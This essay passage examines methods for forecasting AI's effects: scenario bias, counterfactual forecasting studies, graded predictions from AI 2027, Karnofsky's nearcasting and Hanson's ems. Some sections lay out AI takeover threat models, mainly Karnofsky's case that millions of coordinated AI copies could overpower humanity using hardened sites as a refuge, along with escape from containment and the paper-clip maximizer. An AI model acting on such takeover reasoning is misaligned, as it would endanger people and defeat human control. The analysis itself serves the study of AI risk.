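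Scenario writers also tend to favour plans that succeed over plans that fail. A ten-step plan with a 95% chance of success at each step fails about 40% of the time, but the chance that it fails at any particular step is at most 5%, so no single story of failure seems worth telling. This is a reason to distrust detailed stories of an AI takeover and equally detailed stories of how humanity prevents one.

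The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The lower estimate in Istanbul, 0.14%, may have been too low if the first group hadn't thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### Spelling out alternative histories

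Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow disagree about the rules for counterfactuals, but they collaborated on experiments with specialists in world politics, published in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). In one experiment, the specialists judged how likely a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had been at successive dates in October 1962, and how likely a more violent end had been.

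Some of the specialists first had to divide the violent endings into smaller groups, for example by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, and whether it killed few people or many. They gave the violent endings a higher probability than specialists who considered them all at once.

Dividing a set of outcomes into parts shouldn't change its total probability. Suppose a specialist gives peace an 80% chance and violence 20%. When asked separately about two kinds of violence, she gives local fighting 12% and wider fighting 15%. Violence now adds up to 27%, which brings the total with peace to 107%.

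Tetlock and Lebow found that the effect depended on the specialists' *need for closure*, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Specialists with a strong need for closure tended to reject suggestions that history had almost gone another way, especially suggestions that conflicted with a theory they believed. Those with a weaker need were more open to alternatives, but they also inflated the probabilities more when they described the alternatives in detail.

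Nobody knows how likely a nuclear war was in 1962, so the experiment can show whether people's judgements are consistent but not whether they are accurate. It does suggest that a defender of the AI scenario who lists ten ways for the company to take over will probably come to think a takeover likely, and that a critic who lists ten ways for regulators, rivals and customers to stop it will probably come to think it unlikely. Each should estimate the probabilities of both outcomes and check that the two add up to 100%.

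Considering alternatives seems to help people answer questions whose answers can be checked. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the reasons people gave for their forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. Forecasters who weighed opposing views tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.20 among 485 people in a 2019 tournament and 0.28 in an earlier series. Those who asked how often similar things had happened before also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32.

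These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in accuracy. The second habit is also hard to apply to a superhuman AI, because there are few similar cases to count.

### Scoring a world that never happens

Tournaments usually score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

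The scoring formula needs an observed outcome, which a counterfactual doesn't have. A conditional forecast about what happens if the company builds its AI can be scored only if the company builds it. Even then, nobody can observe the same year without the AI, so the claim "If the company had not built it, another one would have" would still be as hard to score.

Without scores, people can go on believing whatever suits them. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock says, for example, that conservatives think it self-evident that the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals think the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway. He compares this to a clinical trial in which the researchers make up the data for the control group.

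The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to deal with this problem. Analysts constantly draw lessons from claims about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. But according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research into which methods produce accurate claims of this kind. FOCUS therefore used computer simulations, in which researchers can change one thing and run history again.

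One of the simulations was the strategy game Civilization V, with the computer playing every side. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes one question, in which forecasters received a 57-page report on a game where the Inca became the leading power and had to predict how the Inca would have fared if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had run the game many times with and without the river.

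Four teams took part in the first round, in 2019. One consisted of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Over a year, 30 of them answered 100 questions about four simulations, including an epidemic and a form of chess. The controls were students of intelligence analysis with no extra training in counterfactuals.

| Team | Accuracy compared with the control group |
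|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN (members of the public, using a structured method) | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | About the same |

Some people are better than others at judging what would have happened, and a good procedure seems to help. Raytheon BBN's volunteers alternated between working alone and discussing their answers, which reduced the risk that they would agree too early. Subject knowledge was less useful than one might expect. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that some people who knew Civilization V well forecast it poorly. According to Quartz, epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the superforecasters were "way off" when they predicted the simulated epidemic themselves.

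Little information about FOCUS is public. Quartz's figures compare the teams with one another but don't show how close any of them came to the truth. Its article appeared in 2020, when only one round was complete and nobody had published research on the results. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) is a conference poster on combining the judgements of small teams. IARPA states that hundreds of people made predictions in the programme, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. No journal article is known to report the programme's overall results.

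### What reruns reveal about errors

A newer study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), gives the kind of detail that is missing for FOCUS, but its forecasters were AI models, not people. The study gave 24 models reports on simulated worlds, asked them what would happen next, and then ran each world forward about 1,000 times. If an event happened in 300 of 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 30%, and a model that had predicted 50% received a penalty of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

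In an open-source game similar to Civilization, the researchers also told the models one fact about what happened later in the game and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference to the probability, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised them too much or too little, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the original ones.

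The average penalty after the revision was 0.119. A forecaster who started with the true probabilities and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging the world as it already was. If the same holds for AI scenarios, a writer could be wrong about the company's prospects mainly because of mistakes about today's economy, rather than about how the AI would change it.

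The models also underestimated growth over long periods, which is strong for most of the quantities in this game. For each quantity, they estimated a value that it had only a 25% chance of exceeding. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, the true outcome exceeded that value about 56% of the time.

The effects of a larger intervention can be easier to predict. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues gave the models scenarios in which 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine. The forecasts were most accurate at 90%, where the average error was less than a third of that at 25%, probably because vaccinating so many people leaves few infections and limits how far off a forecast can be. A superhuman AI might likewise make some questions easier to answer. If it could draft any contract for a few cents, the price people paid for routine drafting would probably collapse, whatever else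 happened.

Simulated worlds are easier to predict than the real one in one important respect, because their rules stay fixed. A dry river doesn't alter the rules of Civilization V, and the vaccine doesn't alter how the simulated disease spreads among unvaccinated people. But a superhuman AI might change the law, the structure of firms and even what people want. Someone who forecasts these simulations well has shown they can trace the effects of a change through a stable system, which is only part of what reasoning about an AI scenario requires.

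### Right about the number, wrong about the world

Forecasters outside the laboratory make a mistake much like the unchanged-world assumption. Lukas Gloor, who writes about AI risk, noticed that he and others sometimes predicted a quantity fairly well but missed the changes it would cause.

His first example is Covid-19. He had expected a larger difference between countries with lockdowns and countries without them, because he overlooked how people would react to news of crowded hospitals. Suppose a forecaster imagines that, without a lockdown, people would keep going to restaurants even when hospitals were full, and so expects 40% of people to catch a disease without a lockdown and 10% with one. If frightened people would stay at home anyway, only 20% might catch it without a lockdown. The lockdown would then prevent infections in 10% of the population, not 30%.

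Gloor found the same mistake in forecasts about AI. Many people who expected AI to improve quickly didn't foresee that using a capable chatbot would make the public take the risks of AI more seriously. Early writers on AI risk also spent much effort on whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer. They paid less attention to the possibility that companies would connect weaker AIs to the internet because customers would pay for them, and would then find it hard to stop.

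Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy foresaw this in 2015, when they argued that companies and armed forces would have strong incentives to give AI systems more and more freedom to act. They could predict this without a complete theory of society, just by observing that an AI that has to wait for human approval is slower than a competitor's AI that doesn't. Their prediction counts against the premise that no theory can predict the changes AI will cause.

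Gloor tentatively suggests writing detailed scenarios as a remedy. A person who describes a week in the life of a city during an epidemic is more likely to notice the empty restaurants than one who only calculates infection rates. Detail can help a writer notice how people would react, but it can also distort the writer's sense of how likely the whole story is, as Tversky and Kahneman warned. It therefore makes sense to write the story first and estimate the probability of its outcome separately.

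### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Daniel Kokotajlo used this approach in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. Each year's history therefore started from a world that included the changes from previous years.

He correctly predicted that companies would turn large language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and that there would be wild excitement about AI by 2023. So he foresaw at least part of the public reaction that Gloor missed.

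Scott Alexander praised the essay highly when he introduced *AI 2027* in April 2025, but he listed two events that came about two years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, and AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022.

Some of Kokotajlo's social predictions were less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. The internet is politically divided, but it has not split in the way he described. He could extrapolate the technology from a few years of steadily larger models, but he had no comparable trend for how people would respond to automated persuasion.

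### *AI 2027* so far

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario's prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. Most of the other predictions were on schedule.

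If the whole timetable ran at 65% of the predicted speed, the 32 months from the scenario's publication to its superhuman AI in December 2027 would take about 49 months, and the AI would arrive in spring 2029. This is only a simple extrapolation from the first few months. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026 is a reason to think progress has since sped up.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but expressing only its author's opinions, had predicted that the scenario would look too fast. It praises the scenario and shares the fear that AI could kill everyone. But it objects that choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining it going smoothly. Wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws disrupt real projects. Some surprises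 speed projects up, but the worst delays are much larger than the biggest speedups.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a project has ten steps, that each step takes one month, and that each has an independent 20% chance of a three-month delay. The story with no delays is more likely than any other single story. Its chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while any particular story with exactly two delays has a chance of

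0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.7%.

But there are 45 ways to have exactly two delays, and many more ways to have some other number. The project takes longer than ten months 89% of the time, and its median length is 16 months. So a writer who chooses the most likely event at every step will end up with the most likely story, but the project in that story will very likely finish too early.

In the forecasts that MIRI published with the criticism, taken from two public forecasting sites, the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031. The scenario's writers also had medians later than the story's dates, so the criticism applies mainly to readers who treat the story as a timetable and to arguments that need all its events to happen by a certain date.

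Predictions about competition, work and government have had mixed results. The table compares some of these predictions, and others from Kokotajlo's earlier essay, with events already described.

| Scenario | Prediction | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | AI matches Diplomacy experts in 2025 | Capability | Late 2022 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Policy | Late 2022 |
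| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Wild excitement about AI by 2023 | Social reaction | Happened |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Internet splits into ideological territories by 2026 | Social reaction | Did not happen in that form |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Capability | About 75% |
| *AI 2027* | Rivals three to nine months behind the leader | Competition | Leads of weeks in November 2026 |
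| *AI 2027* | Turmoil for junior programmers in late 2026 | Social reaction | Fewer entry-level jobs, falling enrolment |

The objection implies that predictions about law, politics and social reaction should be less accurate than predictions about what AI can do. The table only weakly supports this. The prediction of a split internet was the furthest off, but the capability predictions also got the timing wrong, and two of the three predictions about social reaction were broadly right.

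The better evidence for the objection is that *AI 2027*'s account of 2026 contains nothing like the export controls placed on Anthropic's models that June. MIRI's critic had expected the scenario to be wrong about the American government, arguing that it made President Trump too predictable and too willing to defer to advisers. The critic also expected the leading laboratories to stay closer together than they do in the story, and the gaps measured in late 2026 support that.

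A grader who checks the statements in a scenario can easily miss such an omission, because there is no statement to mark as false. The objection is mainly about what writers leave out, so a fairer test would also list the most important events of the period and count how many appear in the scenario. *AI 2027* would lose marks on that test for omitting the export controls, even if every sentence in it about 2026 were true.

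### How much two scenarios can show

These two scenarios are a small and unusual sample. Kokotajlo wrote one and was the lead author of the other. People still discuss the first largely because so much of it came true, while hardly anyone grades the many forgotten forecasts from 2021. The graders weren't neutral either, since Alexander had helped write *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project was grading its own work.

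Even a careful count would prove little with so few predictions. Suppose a grader marked seven of ten capability predictions as right but only four of ten social ones. If those eleven right answers were spread at random across the twenty predictions, at least seven would fall among the capability predictions about 18% of the time. The predictions in a story also depend on one another, so twenty of them contain less information than twenty independent forecasts would. Grading a prediction of "turmoil" also takes more judgement than grading a predicted test score.

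The predictions that can be graded so far also don't cover the disputed case, because they are about years when AI was improving but did not yet beat the best humans at every cognitive task. Good predictions about those years are some evidence that a writer can follow AI's effects step by step while each step is small. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't outperform people at everything until December 2027, and the predictions about how that AI changes the world come after that.

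## When a simplified world is good enough

No AI has ever beaten people at everything, so nobody can have a record of predicting how such an AI would change the world. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, responded to this difficulty by simplifying the question. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a series of essays on *nearcasting*, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives very soon, or in a world otherwise much like today's. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could speed up science and technology enough to make the world deeply unfamiliar.

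Holden Karnofsky's "AI strategy nearcasting" is the most explicit defence of the unchanged-world assumption. The word "nearcasting" is adapted from *nowcasting*, as when FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election held that day, which is easier than predicting the result months ahead. Karnofsky wanted an easier question because he was trying to decide what to do, and an action that helps in one future can do harm in another. For example, a careful company should hurry if the main danger is a reckless rival, but everybody should slow down if the main danger is haste.

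### Magma's last ordinary year

Karnofsky's scenario concerns Magma, an imaginary AI company whose name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It would train the AI by trial and error on many kinds of tasks, with people rating the results. It can also delay for six months to two years to make the AI safer, without much risk that a competitor will release something comparable in the meantime.

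Otherwise little has changed. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet automate all of research, no company has a decisive strategic advantage, and the world economy is growing by less than 30% a year.

Today's world is a much better background for Magma's year than for the company example, because Magma's year comes before the AI arrives and the company example begins the morning after. Karnofsky mostly asks how Magma should train and test its AI and when it should release it, and much of that happens before the AI has changed anything. His follow-up, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, continues past the release, where he allows that the world may already look very unfamiliar.

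He gives several reasons for working this way. A nearcast is a starting point that people can revise by asking how the real future is likely to differ. It also directs attention to worlds where AI arrives early, which will look most like today's and leave the least time to prepare. Even someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely can have reason to study it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early arrival has a 20% chance, and that an hour of planning now is worth five times as much if AI arrives early as it is if AI arrives late. Early arrival then accounts for 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of the hour's expected value, and late arrival for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

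Karnofsky's remaining reason is that people can repeat the exercise every few years and compare the results. There are few better ways to learn, though he doesn't call this one good.

The comparison is already useful. Among public AI models in late 2026, the leader's advantage lasts only weeks, and the American government has forced a company to withdraw its best models. Anyone writing a new nearcast today would have to defend Magma's long head start, perhaps by pointing to unreleased models, and give the government a larger role from the beginning.

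Two researchers who extended Karnofsky's analysis already had doubts about the head start in 2022. They reasoned that Magma might have a lead of more than two years if the leading laboratories cooperated, but less than six months if they competed and stole from one another. A lead between six months and two years, which the scenario assumes, might be unlikely. In Goodman's terms, they were asking whether the head start is cotenable with the rest of the story.

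The same two researchers both accepted Karnofsky's background, but one gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI and the other gave it 56%. Fixing the background had removed one source of disagreement, but they still disagreed greatly about how hard it is to make an advanced AI safe.

### The takeoff Karnofsky doesn't expect

Karnofsky admits that his assumptions fit together only if takeoff is very fast, because he supposes that transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks ordinary. He expects the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine but slower than his scenario requires, and he names this as a key way in which reality will probably differ from the scenario. Christiano's argument that weaker AI will transform the world before stronger AI arrives also suggests this difference.

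He keeps the assumption because the problem is easier to picture when Magma faces one momentous decision in a familiar setting. In a slower takeoff, Magma might be deciding for the twentieth time whether to release a system slightly more capable and dangerous than the last. He thinks it is better to analyse the single decision and then generalize. This is reasonable for questions such as how to test an AI for deception, but riskier for questions about how a company, a government or the public would behave, because people who have been through nineteen such decisions may be much more experienced, or much more careless, than people facing their first.

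One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" suggests unearned credibility, because it sounds like nowcasting but lacks nowcasting's track record and quick feedback. He suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. The complaint is fair, and his name, though clumsier, states the assumption that the world has not been radically transformed.

Karnofsky expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. But he thinks some features of the future are easier to foresee than others, much as we can predict that the world will warm over several decades but not whether it will rain on a given day next month. He trusts predictions about what a technology will be able to do more than predictions about which products people will buy or how they will live. If he is right, a nearcast should be most reliable where it depends least on the public's reactions.

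Another of his arguments shows what happens when somebody fills in the missing background. In a 2022 essay, "AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined", Karnofsky imagined human-level AI arriving by 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so an amount of computing equal to the training run could keep

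10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

copies working for a year. If they turned against people together, they could win without being any cleverer than people.

A reader who tried to turn this essay into a story found that he first had to work out what the United States and China would be doing in 2036. He expected fierce competition over chips, with governments funding and controlling the research. They might use the first human-level AIs for drones, mining and surveillance rather than science. A country that came second would rush to build its own AI and take less care over the AI's goals. He also doubted that any organization could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new employees in a year.

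Yet he still found an AI takeover plausible. Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs having somewhere safe from human interference, and governments afraid of attack might provide it by building hardened research sites with their own power supply. The added background weakened the claim about hundreds of millions of useful workers but strengthened the claim about a refuge. Showing that a scenario leaves out geopolitics therefore doesn't show how including it would change the answer.

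### One new technology, ordinary social science

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson lets far more of the world change. He assumes that brain emulations, which he calls "ems", arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He then works out the effects on wages, cities, politics and family life by applying theories that most specialists in each field accept.

His reasoning about wages shows the method. Suppose employers pay $50 an hour for some kind of work, and the computer running an em costs $2 an hour. Anyone with the right to copy the em can make $48 an hour by starting another copy. People will keep starting copies until competition brings the wage down to about $2. Human workers can't live on that, so they lose their jobs, and those who own shares or land live on the proceeds of a very fast-growing economy.

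Hanson holds today's theories fixed, rather than today's facts as Karnofsky does. His approach resembles a general-equilibrium analysis extended to sociology and engineering. It works as well as it does because an em has a human mind, so what we know about how people compete, form groups and seek status may still apply, even to an em that runs a thousand times faster than a person. We have much less reason to apply those theories to a superhuman AI with no human ancestry. Several of Kulveit's doubts, such as how to count agents that can copy themselves, apply even to ems.

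Hanson's treatment of people who live on investments is also fragile, because it requires the ems to keep respecting the property of slower and economically useless owners. He thinks they might, because they would rely on the same laws to deal with one another. That could hold for a while. But although the em era might last only a year or two by the calendar, an em running a thousand times faster than a person would experience two years as two thousand, and few human legal systems have lasted that long.

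Hanson's premise has since become doubtful as well. In 2026 the most capable AI comes from training on data, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. His deductions may still be correct about a world with ems, but that world will probably not arrive in the order he assumed. His wage argument is the part most worth keeping, because it applies to any workers that somebody can copy cheaply and sell in a competitive market.

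### Writing out every step

Step-by-step scenarios try to avoid holding the rest of the world fixed. The *AI 2027* team wrote its scenario one period at a time, like *What 2026 Looks Like*, then discarded that draft and started again. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

The method forces a writer to decide who does what. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends it as a test for policy proposals. It suggests asking at each point what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, given what everyone else is doing. A scenario in which rivals do nothing for a year fails the equilibrium test unless the writer explains what is stopping them.

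The group found a mistake in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development at a certain point in a story, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance wouldn't exist by then. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. An essay calling for "a verified pause" could easily have missed the problem.

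This method holds the path fixed, because the writer has to choose one branch at every fork. The AI Futures Project says it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability". Readers can't see which details the writer is sure of or which ones the ending depends on. The group also warns that writing a story can make its author more confident without making the confusing parts any clearer.

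The method breaks down fastest where effects build on one another. Through the end of 2026, *AI 2027* could mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI in the scenario speeds up AI research, so progress departs from those trends, and *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much less grounded from then on. The superhuman AI appears in this less grounded part of the scenario.

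Another weakness is the assumption that people follow their incentives. A reader of the AI Futures Project's advice thought the equilibrium test was useless for a government like President Trump's, whose tariffs and export controls the reader attributed to ego or whim. The group had already allowed for people acting against their own interests, as long as the writer gives the reason. But if writers can explain any surprise by a leader's temperament, they can justify almost any ending.

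Even very detailed stories simplify. Kokotajlo admitted in reply to Buterin that what really happens will probably be much less clean than *AI 2027*, whose writers were under pressure to keep it simple and short. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader who admired its detail pointed out that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, although it has legal powers that might allow this and strong political reasons to try.

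Writing several scenarios reduces the dependence on one path. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers five scenarios, built with *morphological analysis*. The analyst lists the main uncertainties, gives each a few possible values, and combines values that are consistent with one another. In one of the five scenarios, AI progress levels off. A policy that does well in all five is safer than one that does well in only one, though five is few compared with the 243 versions of the rivals scenario.

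### Pendulums and paper clips

Physicists simplify even more drastically and still get useful answers. The textbook formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*),

where *L* is its length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes a weightless string, no air and a tiny swing, which no real pendulum has. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to either side, the true time is about 0.2% longer. At 90 degrees, it is about 18% longer. Physicists can calculate these corrections from a fuller theory, so they know when the simple formula is good enough.

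Air resistance is a reaction to a pendulum's movement, and physicists leave it out when it is small. An AI scenario could likewise leave out the reactions of rivals and legislators if they were small enough, but nobody has a theory of society complete enough to calculate how much they would change the outcome. A writer can only try several assumptions about the rest of the world and see how much the conclusion changes.

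Some arguments don't need a realistic background. Bostrom's paper-clip maximizer is meant to refute the claim that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless. Suppose we add rival AIs, a police force and electricity costs to the story, and these stop the machine before it does any damage. The refutation still works, because the machine's goal isn't what prevented the damage.

However, the conclusion is not an estimate of likelihood. Someone who moves from "a harmless goal is no guarantee" to "such a machine will probably destroy us" is making a forecast again, and has to account for the rivals, the police and the electricity bill that the story left out. The story is strong evidence against an engineer's claim that no safeguards are necessary because the goal is innocent, but it is almost no evidence about whether the safeguards an engineer has built will hold.

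### How strange may a case be?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people who divide in two. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up remembering his life. The man can't be identical to both, but he seems to lose nothing important. Parfit used this and similar cases to argue that personal identity matters less than we think.

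Kathleen Wilkes attacked thought experiments about personal identity in *Real People* (1988), and her objection is very close to the one against AI scenarios. She argued that a good thought experiment in science makes clear what is different and what stays the same. If people regularly split in two, we would need to know how often, and whether they could foresee or prevent it. Marriage, inheritance, promises and punishment would have to work differently. The people in that world might not have our concept of a person, so we learn little from our opinion about which of the two resulting people is the original.

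Parfit defended such cases in general by arguing that most people respond to them with strong beliefs about what would happen to themselves, and that the cases reveal those beliefs even if nobody will ever perform the operation. One could also answer Wilkes by making the case smaller. If surgeons divide one patient, once, marriage and inheritance stay as they are for everybody else.

Making the case smaller works less well for AI. A single superhuman AI locked in a laboratory and used for one afternoon would leave the world much as it was, and a writer could use that scenario to ask whether the AI's answers would be safe to follow. But most scenarios are about what happens when the AI works in the economy, and Wilkes's complaint applies at that scale.

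Jakob Elster's "How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?" (2011) examines two objections to using strange cases in ethics. One is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant to them. This has little force for superhuman AI, which people discuss because they may have to deal with it. The other objection is that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. The experiments on detailed stories suggest that this objection is serious, but its force depends on what the writer asks us to judge.

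Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist case is bizarre, but readers need few details to reason about it. In her 1971 defence of abortion, you are kidnapped and wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson asks whether his right to life gives him a right to your body. Nobody needs to know how the hospital is run or what the newspapers say, because the question is about two people and a principle. Her critics mostly object that pregnancy is different from kidnapping, not that the scenario is hard to imagine. Whether an AI company *ought* to share its profits is a somewhat similar question, but whether it *will* share them depends on the rest of the world, including press coverage.

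### Changing the background item by item

A writer who has no theory to calculate corrections can still test a scenario by hand:

1. State exactly what the scenario is supposed to show.
2. List what it keeps as it is.
3. Change each item on the list in turn.
4. Keep only the conclusions that survive, or restate them with the conditions they need.

The second step is the hardest, because people easily overlook their own assumptions. Asking someone who disagrees to add to the list is an easy precaution.

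In the company example, no rival has a comparable AI all year, customers' only alternative is human work at today's prices, and the government leaves the company alone. Three conclusions seem to follow: the company's staff can't judge the AI's hardest work by themselves, the company makes a lot of money, and it should test the AI for six months before releasing it, since no rival is close behind.

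The table shows what happens to each conclusion when one item changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Background | Can staff judge the hardest work unaided? | First-year profit if released now | Chance of catastrophe: release now / wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | No | $9.8 billion | 10% / 4% |
| Weaker AIs already do the work cheaply | No | $1.8 billion | 10% / 4% |
| Government takes half the profit | No | $4.9 billion | 10% / 4% |
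| Careless rival three months behind | No | $2.5 billion | 10% / 23% |

**The conclusion about the staff still holds.** It depends only on the abilities of the AI and of people without AI help, and none of the changes affects those. The staff could ask a rival's AI to check the work, but then they would have to trust an AI whose reasoning they can't fully judge either. The conclusion covers only work that takes as much skill to judge as to do, because some results, such as the factors of a large number, are hard to find but easy to check. Conclusions that hold under every change are often modest, as this one is.

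**The conclusion about money survives, but its size doesn't.** Suppose that customers buy 100 million pieces of work a year from people at $100 each, and that the AI does each for $1. With no competition, the company can charge $99 and make $98 × 100 million = $9.8 billion. If weaker AIs have already brought the price down to $20, it can charge only $19. If a rival with costs of $2 appears after three months, the company earns $98 apiece for a quarter of the year and then has to charge just under $2, which leaves it about $1 apiece:

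0.25 × $9.8 billion + 0.75 × $0.1 billion ≈ $2.5 billion.

Together, the three changes cut the profit to about $0.26 billion, roughly a thirty-seventh of the original figure. Lower prices would probably attract more customers and offset some of this drop. The company profits in every case, but the prediction that it will control the economy within a year fails, because customers are hard to control when they can go to a rival for almost the same price.

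**The advice to wait can reverse.** Say that the AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it now and 4% after six months of testing. With no rival, waiting is clearly better. Now add a careless rival that will release its own AI in three months, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the company waits, the chance that at least one of the two AIs causes a catastrophe is

1 − (0.8 × 0.96) ≈ 23%.

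If it releases its AI now, and that AI can guard completely against the rival's, the chance is only the original 10%.

Karnofsky considers this kind of reversal in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*. He says it is imaginable that Magma should take a real risk with its own AI rather than let others release theirs first, but only as a last resort, because anyone in its position is likely to be biased towards acting first. The calculation supports his caution. If the company's AI gives no protection against the rival's, releasing it now raises the chance of catastrophe to 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%, so waiting is better after all. Releasing now is safer only if the company's AI reduces the risk from the rival's AI from 20% to below about 15%.

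The advice can reverse again when two items change together. If there is a careless rival but the government prevents it from releasing its AI, the figures return to 10% and 4%, and the company should wait. Someone who changed only one item at a time would see that the rival matters but wrongly conclude that the government doesn't. Ten items with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 backgrounds, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. It makes sense to begin with changes likely to occur together, such as a close rival and a government that has already noticed both companies.
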